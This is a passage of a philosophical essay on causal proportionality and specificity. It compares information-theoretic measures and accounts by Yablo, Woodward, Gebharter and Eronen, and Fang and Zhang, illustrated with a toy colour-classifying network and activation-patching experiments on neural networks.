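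Specificity is different from proportionality, even when both are measured numerically. Suppose a second output names the shade. EXACT matches this output one-to-one and carries 3 bits about it, while RED carries 1 bit about it and has a variation of information of 2 bits. EXACT is therefore proportional to the name of the shade, just as RED is proportional to the peck, but the first relation has 3 bits of specificity and the second has 1. No better description of the cause could raise the second figure to 3 bits, because the peck has only two values.

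A cause can also be highly specific but badly described. A variable that combined h with the time of day would still carry 3 bits about the name of the shade, although the time makes no difference. As Bourrat remarks, proportionality is a feature of our description of a causal relationship, not of the relationship itself. But proportionality and specificity do overlap. Woodward notes that if no value of the cause would produce some value of the effect, the cause is less proportional and its influence is limited. Explaining which station is playing by saying that the radio is on fails in both ways.

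### A specific variable in a language model

A highly specific variable in a trained network would be one that a researcher could use as a dial. Consider again the language model that names the capital of France or Germany, and suppose that one group of its activations seems to represent the country. The researcher could measure its influence as follows:

1. Store the group's activations from prompts about 64 countries, in several wordings for each country.
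2. Pick a country at random, patch one of its stored activations into a prompt about Germany, and record the capital that the model names.
3. Repeat this many times, and calculate the mutual information between the country she picked and the capital.

If the model always names the capital of the country she picked, the group carries 6 bits, the entropy of 64 equally likely countries. If the patch takes effect only half the time and the answer otherwise stays "Berlin", the group carries about 3 bits. If every patch makes the model say "I don't know", the group carries 0 bits in this experiment, even though patching it always changes the answer. Comparing the patched runs with an unpatched one would then show that the group acts as a switch. An experiment that used only France and Germany could measure at most 1 bit, so it could not distinguish a dial from a switch.

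She needs the several wordings because a single stored activation per country might also carry other information about its prompt, such as the prompt's length, and she would then mistake the effects of that information for control by the country. She also needs many runs for each country, because with only a few, chance differences in the answers inflate the estimate.

This experiment measures influence on only one output, so she has to measure others to find out how selective the patch is, in Woodward's sense of one cause for one effect. She could ask the patched model about the country's currency, or check whether it has started to answer in French. If the currency changes along with the capital, the group probably represents the country as a whole. That makes it a good variable for explaining many answers, but a poor place to intervene if she wants to correct only the capital.

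Some interventions on a network have large effects but little specificity. Suppose raising one activation makes the model answer in French instead of English. If an experimenter uses only two settings of that activation, her choice between them carries at most 1 bit of information about the answer, however long the answer is. The prompt and the weights determine most of what the French sentences say, much as a salamander embryo's cells already have the ability to build a head before a signal triggers them to do it.

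## Formal measures of proportionality itself

EXACT and RED each carry 1 bit about whether the colour network pecks, so mutual information alone can't show that EXACT has too much detail. In 2017 Arnaud Pocheville, Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz proposed a way to measure proportionality that uses a second quantity as well. According to Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, they look for the cause variable C that, for a given effect E,

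- maximises I(E; C), the information that setting C gives about E; and
- minimises H(C | E), the uncertainty about C that remains once we know E.

EXACT and RED both reach the maximum of 1 bit on the first quantity. On the second, which penalises unnecessary detail, EXACT scores 2 bits and RED scores 0, so RED is more proportional. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* presents only the first quantity as the 2017 measure, and on that version the two variables would tie.

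### One ratio

The two aims can conflict, because a coarser variable may have less surplus detail but also settle less about the effect. Gebharter and Eronen combine them in a single ratio:

proportionality = I(E; C) / H(C, E).

H(C, E) is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about the cause and the effect taken together. The ratio equals 1 minus the normalised variation of information that Bourrat uses, so here a one-to-one match scores 1 and no connection scores 0. Gebharter and Eronen connect the ratio with the two clauses of Woodward's 2010 definition. A claim that leaves the effect uncertain does badly on clause (a), and one that includes alternative states of the cause that make no difference to the effect does badly on clause (b).

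The choice of denominator affects the result. The table shows the same mutual information divided by three different entropies. The eight colours are equally likely, and SCARLET/CYAN is again limited to its own two values.

| Variable | Divided by the cause's entropy | Divided by the joint entropy | Divided by the effect's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXACT | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| RED | 1 | 1 | 1 |
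| SCARLET | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| SCARLET/CYAN | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first ratio does not measure proportionality, because it is not lowered by any uncertainty about the effect that remains once the cause is known. Suppose a second output names the shade. RED has 1 bit of entropy and carries 1 bit of information about that output, so its first ratio is 1, although knowing that the colour is red doesn't tell us which shade it is. Dividing by the joint entropy instead gives 1/3. The third ratio is the share of the effect's uncertainty that the cause removes. Gebharter and Eronen call it the specificity of the cause and use it to measure causal power.

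SCARLET/CYAN scores 1 in every column only because we assumed that no other colours occur. Under that assumption, EXACT, RED and SCARLET would also score 1 in every column, since each would take only two values. A fair comparison needs the same probabilities for every candidate, but when all eight colours occur, SCARLET/CYAN has no value for six of them.

### What a coarse variable cannot add

Gebharter and Eronen use these ratios to assess the claim that higher-level causes are autonomous, in the sense of having powers that their lower-level realizers lack. They make four main assumptions:

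1. The lower-level state fixes the higher-level one, as a complete brain state would fix whether someone is in pain.
2. Several lower-level states can realize the same higher-level state.
3. A cause's power over an effect is its specificity, measured by the third ratio.
4. An explanation is better the more it tells us about what would have happened if the cause had been different.

They set aside practical reasons for preferring a coarse explanation, such as its being easier to compute.

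If we know someone's exact brain state, we already know whether she is in pain, so learning that she is in pain tells us nothing more about the effect. But if we know only that she is in pain, learning her exact brain state may tell us more. The higher-level variable can therefore be at most as specific as the lower-level one. Given the fourth assumption, a higher-level explanation can likewise be at most as good as a lower-level one.

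Proportionality can favour the less specific variable. In one of their examples, four equally likely brain states realize two mental states.

| Brain state | Mental state | Probability of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.5 |
| 2 | first | 0.8 |
| 3 | second | 0.2 |
| 4 | second | 0.2 |

Learning the mental state removes about 16% of the uncertainty about the effect, and learning the brain state removes about 20%. Yet the mental state is more proportional, with a ratio of 0.085 against 0.069, because the brain state has twice as much entropy. Always choosing the more proportional variable would therefore mean choosing the one that removes less uncertainty in this case. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that specificity matters for autonomy and proportionality is irrelevant to it.

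Gebharter and Eronen do agree with List and Menzies that which level is more proportional depends on the system. If all the realizers of a higher-level state give the effect the same probability, the higher-level variable is at least as proportional as the lower-level one. They offer this condition as a probabilistic version of List and Menzies' realization-insensitivity, and point out that it fails even if one realizer gives the effect a probability of 0.7 and another 0.69. They expect such differences to be very common in brains, though they offer no measurements. The higher-level variable can also be more proportional when the condition fails, as in the table, where brain states 1 and 2 have different effects.

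Their argument doesn't rule out higher-level variables as causes. RED has a specificity of 1, the same as EXACT. They also reject the rule that only the most proportional candidate is a cause, partly because one candidate may be more proportional than another by an arbitrarily small margin.

It also does not settle Yablo's question. He prefers red to scarlet because Sophie's peck did not require scarlet, not because red gives her trainers more control over her. If a finer variable fixes the value of a coarser one, the coarser one carries no more information than the finer one, and a defender of RED can accept this. The fourth assumption also does not penalize irrelevant detail, so anyone who thinks such detail makes an explanation worse will reject it. Gebharter and Eronen acknowledge that other accounts of explanatory power may lead to different results.

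They also object that the proportionality ratio reflects how well we can infer the cause from the effect, as well as the effect from the cause, whereas power should run in one direction. This objection is less persuasive, because the ratio still depends on which variable we set. If we treated the output as the cause and h as the effect, the ratio would be 0, because forcing the output to be "peck" doesn't change h.

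On their reading, Woodward gave up proportionality for specificity when he replaced (P) with (P*), which has no clause against idle values. The third column of the table above supports this reading for EXACT and RED, which tie there as they do under (P*). The reading does not fit SCARLET/CYAN, which has a specificity of 1 on its own two values even though omitting six colours counts against it under (P*).

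### Seven ways of not being scarlet

Gebharter and Eronen have to average over realizers. In their example, the first mental state has two equally common realizers. One gives the effect a probability of 0.5, and the other, brain state 2, gives it a probability of 0.8. Bringing about the mental state therefore gives the effect a probability of 0.65, which would be higher if brain state 2 were more common.

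Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, use determinate effects instead of averages. They start from what Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines called an ambiguous manipulation, an intervention that can be carried out in more than one way. Fang and Zhang say that an intervention has a determinate effect if every way of carrying it out gives the effect the same probability. In the colour network, "make it not scarlet" is ambiguous because h has seven other values. Three of them produce a peck and four do not, so the intervention has no determinate effect. "Make h above 0" is also ambiguous, but its effect is determinate because all four ways of doing it produce a peck.

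To find the right variable, they draw on causal feature learning, a method from machine learning that Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt introduced for images in 2014. Its motivating problem was to start from the individual pixels of a picture and work out which feature, such as a red traffic light, makes a self-driving car stop. The idea is to

1. list the fine-grained states that the cause can be in;
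2. find, for each state, the probability of each value of the effect if we set the cause to that state; and
3. put two states in the same group if and only if those probabilities are the same.

Each group is one value of the new variable. In the colour network, the probability of a peck is 1 when h is set to 4, 3, 2 or 1 and 0 when h is set to any other value, so the two groups are the two values of RED.

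In Gebharter and Eronen's example, causal feature learning sorts the brain states into three groups: state 1, state 2, and states 3 and 4 together. The resulting variable carries exactly as much information about the effect as the full brain state does, and omits only the distinction between states 3 and 4, which makes no difference to the effect. Its proportionality ratio is 0.084, slightly below the mental state's 0.085. A simpler cause can have a higher ratio even if it loses some relevant information, but causal feature learning does not allow that loss.

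Fang and Zhang define a proportional cause variable as one that meets two conditions:

- Each of its values has a determinate effect.
- No coarser variable has this property.

The first condition extends Yablo's condition that a cause be enough for its effect to cases where the effect is only probable. The second serves the same purpose as his condition that the cause be required for the effect.

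They also define "coarser" to cover variables with missing values. One variable is coarser than another if every value of the second guarantees some value of the first, and every value of the first is guaranteed by at least one value of the second. RED is coarser than SCARLET/CYAN because scarlet guarantees red and cyan guarantees not red. It is not coarser than a variable whose only values are scarlet and crimson, because neither guarantees not red.

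| Variable | Determinate effects? | Coarser variable with determinate effects? | Proportional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXACT | yes | RED | no |
| RED | yes | none | yes |
| SCARLET | no | not needed | no |
| SCARLET/CYAN | yes | RED | no |

On Fang and Zhang's account, RED is the highest-level variable with determinate effects, so it alone is proportional. This rules out Franklin-Hall's variable, which Gebharter and Eronen's ratio does not penalise. Causal feature learning in its original form could not rule it out either, because it compares only different groupings of the same set of states. Fang and Zhang also fault SCARLET more because "not scarlet" is too broad than because "scarlet" is too narrow, which is the usual complaint.

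### What the higher-level claim entails

Fang and Zhang also give a reason for preferring the coarser of two variables with determinate effects. They call X a determinate cause of Y if every value of X has a determinate effect on Y and at least two of those effects differ. They prove that if a variable is a determinate cause, so is every finer version of it.

RED illustrates the proof. Every shade of red produces a peck and no other colour does, so if we replace "red" with scarlet and "not red" with cyan, the two narrower values still have determinate effects, and those effects still differ. The claim that RED is a determinate cause therefore entails the same claim about SCARLET/CYAN, and about each of the other 15 variables that pair one red with one other colour. The converse does not hold, because if the network pecked only at scarlet, SCARLET/CYAN would be a determinate cause and RED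 would not.

We can measure the difference by counting networks. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways of assigning "peck" or "no peck" to the eight values of h.

| Claim | Assignments that make it true |
|---|---|
| EXACT is a determinate cause | 254 |
| SCARLET/CYAN is a determinate cause | 128 |
| RED is a determinate cause | 2 |

The claim about EXACT rules out only the two networks whose output never changes, while the claim about RED rules out every network except the actual one and the one that pecks at everything except red.

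Fang and Zhang conclude that the higher-level claim is more informative, while Gebharter and Eronen say that a higher-level cause can never be more informative. These conclusions are compatible because they concern different information. Gebharter and Eronen consider what we learn about the output from the variable's *value*, and "h is 4" and "h is above 0" are equally useful for that. Fang and Zhang consider what we learn about the network from the fact that the variable is a *cause*.

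Their argument is a good reason to prefer RED to SCARLET/CYAN, but a weaker reason to prefer it to EXACT. Someone who explains the output with EXACT would normally also say which values of h lead to a peck, as Hitchcock does with the weight of his picture. That fuller claim is true of only one of the 256 networks, as is the claim that the network pecks if and only if h is above 0, so EXACT and RED tie again, as they do under (P*). The claim about SCARLET/CYAN is still true of 64 networks if we add the two outputs to it. Fang and Zhang say that their result applies only to certain common kinds of causal statement, and that a lower-level explanation may describe mechanisms that have no higher-level description.

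### Computing the measures for a trained network

Suppose an image classifier labels each picture "red" or "not red", and a researcher wants to know how proportional different descriptions of one layer are to the label. To calculate Gebharter and Eronen's ratio, she needs a rule that sorts activation vectors into the values of each candidate variable, the results of patching those vectors into the layer, and a probability for each value. *Measuring Causal Specificity* showed that specificity has no definite size without such probabilities, and the same is true of proportionality. The obvious choice of probabilities is the frequency of each value in some collection of images.

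This works for a coarse variable, but not for the exact vectors. In a large layer, hardly any two images produce the same vector, so the entropy of the exact vector depends on how many images she used. It is 10 bits for 1,024 images and 20 bits for 1,048,576. If half the images get the label "red" and the layer fully determines the label, the exact vector has a proportionality of 0.1 with the smaller collection and 0.05 with the larger, although the network is the same. A coarse variable that matches the label one to one has a proportionality of 1 with both. She can therefore trust the ranking, but not the size of the gap between the scores. Specificity avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the entropy of the cause.

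Fang and Zhang's test doesn't require probabilities for the values of the cause, but it does require the effect of every fine-grained state, and nobody can patch in every possible vector. The researcher can show that "red" is not determinate by finding two vectors in that group with different effects, but testing a sample can't prove that no such pair exists. If she patches only some of the layer's units, the output will also depend on the other units, so she must either hold those fixed or decide how often each combination of their values occurs.

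The test also treats two effects as the same only if they are exactly equal. A classifier usually computes a probability for each label, and two different activation vectors will almost never give exactly the same probabilities. If those probabilities are the effect to be explained, nearly every vector will form its own group, and the proportional variable will be hardly coarser than the exact activations. A researcher could explain only which label gets the highest probability, or treat nearly equal probabilities as equal, but the account has no rule for how close they should be.

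*Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* describes David Kinney's 2019 proposal for setting such a tolerance, which is to ask how much someone would pay to learn the value of the finer variable, rather than the coarser one, before she acts. Take Gebharter and Eronen's four brain states, and suppose she wins a dollar for correctly guessing whether the effect will occur. She will be right 72.5% of the time whether she knows the mental state or the brain state, because her best guess is the same except in brain state 1, where the odds are even and either guess is equally good. She should therefore pay nothing extra to learn the brain state, even though it carries more information.

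Kinney and Lombrozo (2024) develop a formal theory in which choosing variables for a causal model means finding the best compression of the environment. The right amount of detail depends on what the person using the causal model wants to do. A researcher who needs only an image classifier's top label can ignore small differences in its probabilities, but one who uses those probabilities to decide which images a person should check may need to keep them.

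## Is an over-detailed cause false or only a worse explanation?

SCARLET is faulty on all four versions of proportionality, but they differ on what the fault is. List and Menzies hold that "the target's being scarlet caused the peck" is false, because a property that fails either of their two conditionals is not a cause. Philosophers call this view strong proportionality. On Woodward's view, called weak proportionality, the claim is true but leaves out how Sophie responds to other reds. The two views imply the same output for every patch in the colour network, so no experiment on the network could show which is right.

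### Two readings of Yablo

Yablo's 2001 principle that c causes e *only if* no part of c screens it off sounds strong. His 1992 paper takes a milder view. On page 277, which Woodward cites for the weaker reading, Yablo denies that proportionality is necessary for causation and says that the more proportional of two candidates is "normally" preferable. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the literature, quotes this passage and says that attributing the strong view to him is an error.

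The two texts conflict if we take "only if" literally. The 2001 wording is probably a simplification, because Yablo allowed exceptions both before and after it. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, the survey's sequel, reports that he conceded in a note to the 1992 paper that effects with backup causes are a problem for proportionality as a constraint. In 2003 he wrote that proportionality has to be traded off against naturalness (roughly, how far a property marks a real division in the world).

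Even on the milder reading, Yablo disagrees with Woodward, because he still counts only one of the two candidates as *the* cause. Woodward counts both as causes and ranks only the explanations that cite them.

### A dog bite and a detonator

A good argument that over-detailed causal claims are false comes from an example by Michael McDermott, which *Part II* discusses. A dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so the terrorist pushes the detonator with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to push with his left hand. If pushing with his left hand caused the explosion, and causes of causes are causes, then the bite caused the explosion. But the bite doesn't seem to have caused it, since he would have set off the bomb anyway. This is a reason to deny that pushing with his left hand caused the explosion.

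On the strong view, the causal chain from the bite to the explosion breaks in the middle. The explosion required that he push the detonator, but not that he use his left hand, so the left-handed push did not cause it. And the bite did not cause him to push the detonator, since he was going to do that with one hand or the other.

The colour network has a similar chain. Suppose someone replaces a crimson card with a scarlet one just before the run. The swap causes h to be 4 instead of 3. If h being 4 caused the output "peck", the swap seems to have caused that output too, although the crimson card would also have produced it.

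A defender of weak proportionality can block the conclusion by specifying contrasts. It made a difference to the output that h was 4 rather than −4, but the swap only made h 4 rather than 3, which made no difference. The strong view also fails in some cases of this kind. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker and he ducks and survives, the boulder caused him to duck and ducking caused him to survive, but we would not say that the boulder caused him to survive. Ducking does not seem too detailed a description of what saved him, so proportionality gives us no reason to deny that it caused his survival.

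### McDonnell's argument

The strong view is also attractive because it seems to solve the exclusion problem. If the exact brain state did not cause the movement, it cannot exclude the intention as a cause. McDonnell (2017) argues in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* that the drawbacks of this solution are too great. McDonnell criticizes List and Menzies, and also Lei Zhong, who published a similar pair of conditions in 2014, stated in terms of interventions. Both accounts rely on Woodward's theory of causation for their credibility, but Woodward wrote in 2015, "I do not regard proportionality as a necessary condition for causation".

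McDonnell then considers three things that anyone might say:

- Socrates' drinking hemlock caused him to die.
- Suzy's throwing the rock caused the window to break.
- The dog's bark caused the baby to wake.

Other poisons would have killed Socrates, a brick would have broken the window, and a slammed door would have woken the baby, so the causes we actually name are over-detailed in the way that scarlet is for Sophie. A theory that makes the scarlet claim false therefore seems to make these three claims false too, along with much else that people say. Philosophers test theories of causation against ordinary examples like these, so a theory that rejects most of them undermines its own evidence. It may also conflict with our judgements of responsibility. *Part II* also discusses an example in which Lucy drops a rock on a sandcastle. Any object with enough momentum would have destroyed it, so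 the proportional cause may not include Lucy at all.

List and Menzies could reply that the hemlock claim is false only if Socrates would otherwise have taken another poison. McDonnell points out that the story of Sophie doesn't mention a nearby crimson card either, yet List and Menzies' treatment of such cases assumes that another realizer would have taken the actual one's place.

Jennifer McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends the strong view by treating causal claims as relative to the alternatives speakers take for granted. When we say hemlock killed Socrates, we normally assume the alternative was that he drank no hemlock and lived. On that assumption, drinking hemlock is proportional to his death and the claim is true. McDonnell objects that people agree about such examples without knowing any of these details. McDonald answers that listeners fill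 them in as they do in conversation, by assuming that whatever the speaker mentions is relevant.

This keeps ordinary claims true, but it also makes the scarlet claim true in some settings. McDonald accepts that near a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, a chip's being scarlet causes the pigeon to peck. Jäger used a very similar case, the box with two disks, as an objection to List and Menzies.

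McDonnell's other counterexample involves a backup cause. Suzy throws the only rock and breaks the window, but Billy would have thrown it if she hadn't. The window would then have broken without Suzy's throw, which therefore fails the negative conditional. What passes is "a child's throw", and almost nobody thinks that this caused the window to break *instead of* Suzy's throw. One could try to connect Suzy to the window through an intermediate event, such as the rock's passing a point that Billy's throw would have missed. Her throw is proportional to that event, and we may suppose that event proportional to the breaking, but her throw is still not proportional to the breaking. So proportional causation is not transitive. (The example does less damage to List and Menzies than to Zhong, because they restrict their definition to systems without backup causes.)

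If a defender of proportionality concedes that over-detailed causal claims are true but explain less well, the intention may give the better explanation of the movement, but the exact brain state is still a cause of it. The exclusion argument is about causes, so the concession does not weaken it. McDonnell concludes that proportionality cannot rescue higher-level causes, whether over-detailed claims are false or only worse explanations, and suggests asking whether those causes need rescuing. Perhaps physics contains all the causes, while psychology and biology still provide explanations that physics cannot replace.

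I think the argument succeeds against using proportionality to rescue higher-level causes, but they have another defence. Woodward's minimal test counts both RED and EXACT as causes, and Yablo's observation that crimson does not compete with red explains why having both is harmless. The strong view needs something like that observation anyway. *Part II* notes that the exclusion argument can be restated in terms of what is *sufficient* for an effect, and the exact brain state remains sufficient even if we refuse to call it a cause. Someone who can show that the intention can also be a cause when the brain state is sufficient has answered the exclusion argument without denying that the brain state is a cause.

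Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, also argues against making the two levels compete. He claims that Yablo's account faces counterexamples in which a mental cause is out of proportion to its effect, and that any theory on which mental states compete with their physical realizers faces similar ones.

### What the listener infers

If the scarlet claim is true, we need to explain why it sounds wrong. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, derive the preference for "red" from the purposes of conversation. In their example, Alice and Bob watch a pigeon peck at a scarlet target. Alice knows how the pigeon behaves. Bob knows that it pecks at scarlet and not at an empty target, but he doesn't know whether it pecks at crimson or blue. He wants to buy targets for a demonstration, and he succeeds only if he buys exactly the colours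 the pigeon pecks at.

| Colours that get a peck | Alice's most useful true answer |
|---|---|
| scarlet only | because it is scarlet |
| scarlet and crimson | because it is red |
| scarlet and blue | because it is scarlet or blue |
| all three | because it is coloured |

In fact the pigeon pecks at scarlet and crimson. If Bob takes Alice's words literally, "red" leaves him with two possibilities and "scarlet" with at least three. But he also considers why she chose her words. If she says "red", he reasons that she would have said "coloured" if blue also worked, so he buys scarlet and crimson. If she says "scarlet", he reasons that she would have given a broader answer if one were true, so he wrongly buys only scarlet.

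Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by how much it improves the listener's expected result. Suppose Bob considers the four possibilities equally likely, so a guess succeeds a quarter of the time. "Red" raises his chance of success from 1/4 to 1, which gives it a score of 3/4. "Scarlet" lowers his chance to 0, for a score of −1/4. Both answers are true, but "scarlet" leaves Bob worse off than if Alice had said nothing.

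Thomas Bontly had proposed a simpler version of this idea in 2005. On his version, speakers should say no more than the conversation needs, so mentioning a detail implies that it mattered. Cei Maslen objected that a more detailed causal claim may not contain more information. The new account avoids this objection because "scarlet" is the less informative answer in Alice's case. It misleads Bob in the same way that "some of the guests left" is misleading when all of them left.

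The account also predicts that the available words affect what people infer. English has no single word for "scarlet or blue". If that phrase is too much trouble to say, Bob can't conclude from "scarlet" that blue doesn't work, since Alice might have said "scarlet" whether or not blue works.

This weakens the case for strong proportionality, because our discomfort with the scarlet answer is no longer evidence that it is false. It doesn't refute that view, since its defenders can say that the answer both misleads Bob and is false. A better test uses a listener who already knows the whole pattern. Neither answer would change what he does, so both would score 0. Anyone who still thinks "red" is the better answer must have a reason that doesn't depend on communication, such as Yablo's point that scarlet was not required.

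### Must we leave the detail out?

People who accept that over-detailed claims are true still disagree about whether the detail is a fault or only something we may omit. Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg and a round hole suggests that it is a fault. We could explain why the peg doesn't fit by describing the exact physical state of the peg and the board. That description would include their shapes somewhere, but it would not show that the shapes were what mattered, or that a peg made of a different material would also have failed to fit.

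Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's theory implies that more detail makes an explanation better, not worse. In his 2003 book and his work with Hitchcock, Woodward holds that the best explanations answer the most questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A complete low-level account represents more of what the effect depends on, so it answers more of these questions. For example, we can explain a car's acceleration by saying that the driver pressed the pedal, or by describing how all the parts of the engine interact. The longer explanation covers everything the shorter one does, as well as what would happen if one of those parts failed.

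We can test this charge on the colour network. RED and EXACT do equally well on questions about patching h. But if we ask what the output would have been with a threshold of 3.5 instead of 0, we can answer "peck" if we know that h was 4, but not if we know only that it was above 0. So Franklin-Hall is right about questions about changes to the mechanism itself.

Woodward largely concedes the point. In 2018 he claimed only that proportionality "can license the use of coarse-grained variables", and denied that it requires them. *Part II* describes this as giving up on trying to show that higher-level explanations are objectively superior. He can still reply that we should compare only explanations that somebody can produce. *Autonomy generalised* extends his idea of conditional irrelevance into an account in which a higher level can be partly autonomous.

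Harding and colleagues take a middle position, in which an answer's value is its usefulness minus the effort of producing and understanding it. Suppose a thatched house burns down in a drought and Bob wants to know whether to replace his own thatched roof. "Because of the thatch" is all he needs to know. "Because of the thatch and the drought" is just as useful for that decision, so it is a worse answer if it takes more effort to produce or understand. If he were also thinking of moving somewhere wetter, the extra detail might be worth the effort.

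### Which claims people prefer

Lien and Cheng (2000), in *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, studied the level of detail at which people learn a cause. Participants saw substances that varied in colour and shape, and learned which ones made plants bloom. They could group the colours narrowly or broadly, for instance into warm and cool. They tended to choose the grouping with the largest contrast, which is the probability of the effect when the cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent.

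This contrast also favours RED in the colour network. If the eight colours are equally likely, the contrast is 1 for RED, because every red gets a peck and no other colour does. For SCARLET it is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57, because three of the seven other colours also get a peck. A category that is too broad also scores lower than RED. For "red or yellow" the contrast is 4/5 − 0, or 0.8, because one of its five colours gets no peck.

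Kinney and Lombrozo tested their 2024 theory of compressed causal models in six studies with 2,364 participants. Participants preferred the more compressed model when it lost no information. When it lost information, they preferred it only if that information would not have helped with the decisions they expected to make. This fits Woodward's view that explanations can omit irrelevant detail, but it also suggests that people omit detail that makes a real difference when they have no use for it.

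Neither result shows that people consider the over-detailed claim false, because we can prefer one true claim to another. Research on other causal preferences gives an example. When an effect needs two factors, people tend to cite the rarer one as the cause, and when either factor is enough, they tend to cite the more common one. Harding and colleagues explain this by how often changing each factor would change the effect. Suppose 10% of houses have thatched roofs and there is a drought 60% of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference 60% of the time and changing the weather only 10%, so the roof is more useful to cite. If either is enough, the figures are 40% for the roof and 90% for the weather. When a thatched house burns during a drought, the thatch and the drought are both causes in either situation, and only people's preference between them changes.

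A more direct experiment would teach participants that Sophie pecks at every shade of red, then ask them separately whether "it was scarlet" is a true account of the cause and whether it is a good explanation. If most people called it true but a poor explanation, defenders of the strong view would have to explain why ordinary judgements about causes are so often mistaken. If most called it false, McDonnell's argument from ordinary claims would be somewhat weaker. The experiment could also vary how much the imagined listener knows, since on the communication account the preference for "red" should shrink when the listener already knows that Sophie pecks at every shade.

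Such results would show what people mean by "cause", but not whether scientists should use the word that way or whether the exact state of a brain or network excludes higher-level causes.

### Reporting exact activations

Suppose a researcher runs the colour network on scarlet and records that h was 4. The dispute is about what she may go on to claim, not whether her record is true.

| Claim | Strong proportionality | Weak proportionality |
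|---|---|---|
| h was 4 | true | true |
| h's being 4 caused the output "peck" | false | true, but leaves out the other values |
| Any value other than 4 would have given "no peck" | false | false |
| h was 4, and the output is "peck" whenever h is above 0 | true | true |

A reviewer who accepts the strong view would ask her to withdraw the second claim, while one who accepts the weak view would ask her to add to it. In practice, both would ask her to follow the rule in the last row.

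Without that rule, a colleague may take the second claim to mean the third. If he wants to stop the network pecking, he might lower h from 4 to 3 and find that it still pecks. In a large network, he may have a complete and exact list of activations and still not know which of several thousand numbers to change, or by how much.

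## Which alternatives to the actual state count?

In the colour network, the exact value of h, 4, may or may not seem important, depending on whether we compare the actual run with one where h is 3 or one where h is −4. Every version of proportionality relies on such comparisons, but the versions differ in how they choose them. Yablo, like List and Menzies, uses the situations most similar to the actual one, so it matters whether the disk, had it not been crimson, would have been blue or another shade of red. Woodward considers all the values that interventions could produce, and the specificity measures need a probability for each value.

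### The same network with different inputs

SCARLET carries only 0.14 bits about the output when the eight colours are equally likely. Suppose half of the values we patch in still come from red inputs, but nine in ten of those are scarlet. Scarlet then has a probability of 0.45, the three other reds share 0.05, and the other four colours share 0.5.

If h is 4, the output is certain. If h is not 4, which happens 55% of the time, the chance of a peck is 0.05/0.55, or 9%, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty. SCARLET therefore carries 1 − 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.76 bits. The table also gives Gebharter and Eronen's proportionality ratio, with each group's probability divided equally among its colours.

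| Variable | Bits, equal colours | Bits, mostly scarlet reds | Ratio, equal colours | Ratio, mostly scarlet reds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXACT | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| RED | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SCARLET | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

SCARLET is now more proportional than EXACT instead of less, even though the network hasn't changed. RED ranks first under any distribution in which both outputs occur, because it matches the output one-to-one.

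When no variable matches the output perfectly, changing the probabilities of the inputs can change even which variable ranks first. In the version of the network that pecks at every red except vermilion, if all colours are equally likely, RED carries 0.55 bits about whether the network pecks and SCARLET carries 0.20. If half the inputs are red, and those are half scarlet and half vermilion, SCARLET carries 0.81 bits and RED carries 0.31.

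Applying Woodward's (P*) requires a specified range of possible values, though not their probabilities. If scarlet and cyan were the only possible inputs and we considered no other values of h, SCARLET would omit no relevant dependence.

### Possible, actual and biologically normal variation

Biologists have the same problem when they compare DNA with splicing, and *Measuring Causal Specificity* considers more than one way to choose the probabilities. One is the maximum-entropy distribution, which treats all possible states as equally likely and so measures the control a cause could give. Another is the distribution in an actual population, which measures how far the cause accounts for the differences found there.

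The choice of alternatives matters for the fruit fly gene DSCAM, from which splicing can make 38,016 proteins. Weber's *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* reports that Griffiths and colleagues calculated the causal specificity of splicing among the neurons of a fly's brain as 15.2 bits, and that of DNA as 0 bits. Counting only actual variation suits someone who asks why two of these neurons make different versions of the protein, since their DNA is the same.

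Weber objects that the results of this approach change with the abundance of each variant in whatever population we happen to study, which makes comparisons across contexts difficult. He also points out that the 15.2 bits assume equally common splice variants, which no real population is likely to have. (Griffiths and colleagues lacked data on the real frequencies.)

But he also rejects counting everything that is possible. We could imagine splicing machinery that changes the sequence it recognises after every cut. It would be physically possible, and counting it would make splicing enormously specific, but no cell could get such machinery by any normal route. Weber therefore admits only alternatives that a "biologically normal" intervention could produce. Such an intervention must

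1. be something that natural processes could also bring about with a non-negligible probability; and
2. leave the rest of the organism able to function normally.

Mutations in DNA can meet both conditions. For a protein of 333 amino acids, Weber counts the ways to choose two positions and put any of the 20 amino acids at each:

log₂(333 × 332 / 2 × 20²) ≈ 24.4 bits.

This is more than the 15.2 bits for splicing, even though he has allowed only two mutations.

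Griffiths and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They replied that splicing machinery evolves too, so its normal variation is also greater than any one population shows, and that we must apply the same standard of relevance to genetic and non-genetic causes. Weber answers that to measure what splicing contributes, we must hold the RNA fixed, and that RNA contains signals that the present enzymes recognise. Enzymes that recognised different signals would probably find none in it, so there would be no splicing.

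This is a good reply about splicing, but Weber's figure for DNA treats all the double mutants as equally likely, a weakness he criticises in others. If one cell in a thousand had such a mutation and the rest had the original sequence, DNA would carry about 0.04 bits. His two conditions restrict which alternatives count but don't determine how much weight each one gets. They are more convincing when a biologist wants to know what a gene could do than when she wants to explain differences among the cells she is studying.

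### Zero, the average or another run

To test whether a unit matters, a researcher can replace its activation with zero (zero ablation), with its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or with its value from another run (resample ablation). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network. The average isn't automatically neutral either, as the colour network shows.

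| Replacement for h | New value | Run on scarlet | Run on cyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | output changes | output stays |
| Mean, equal colours | 0 | output changes | output stays |
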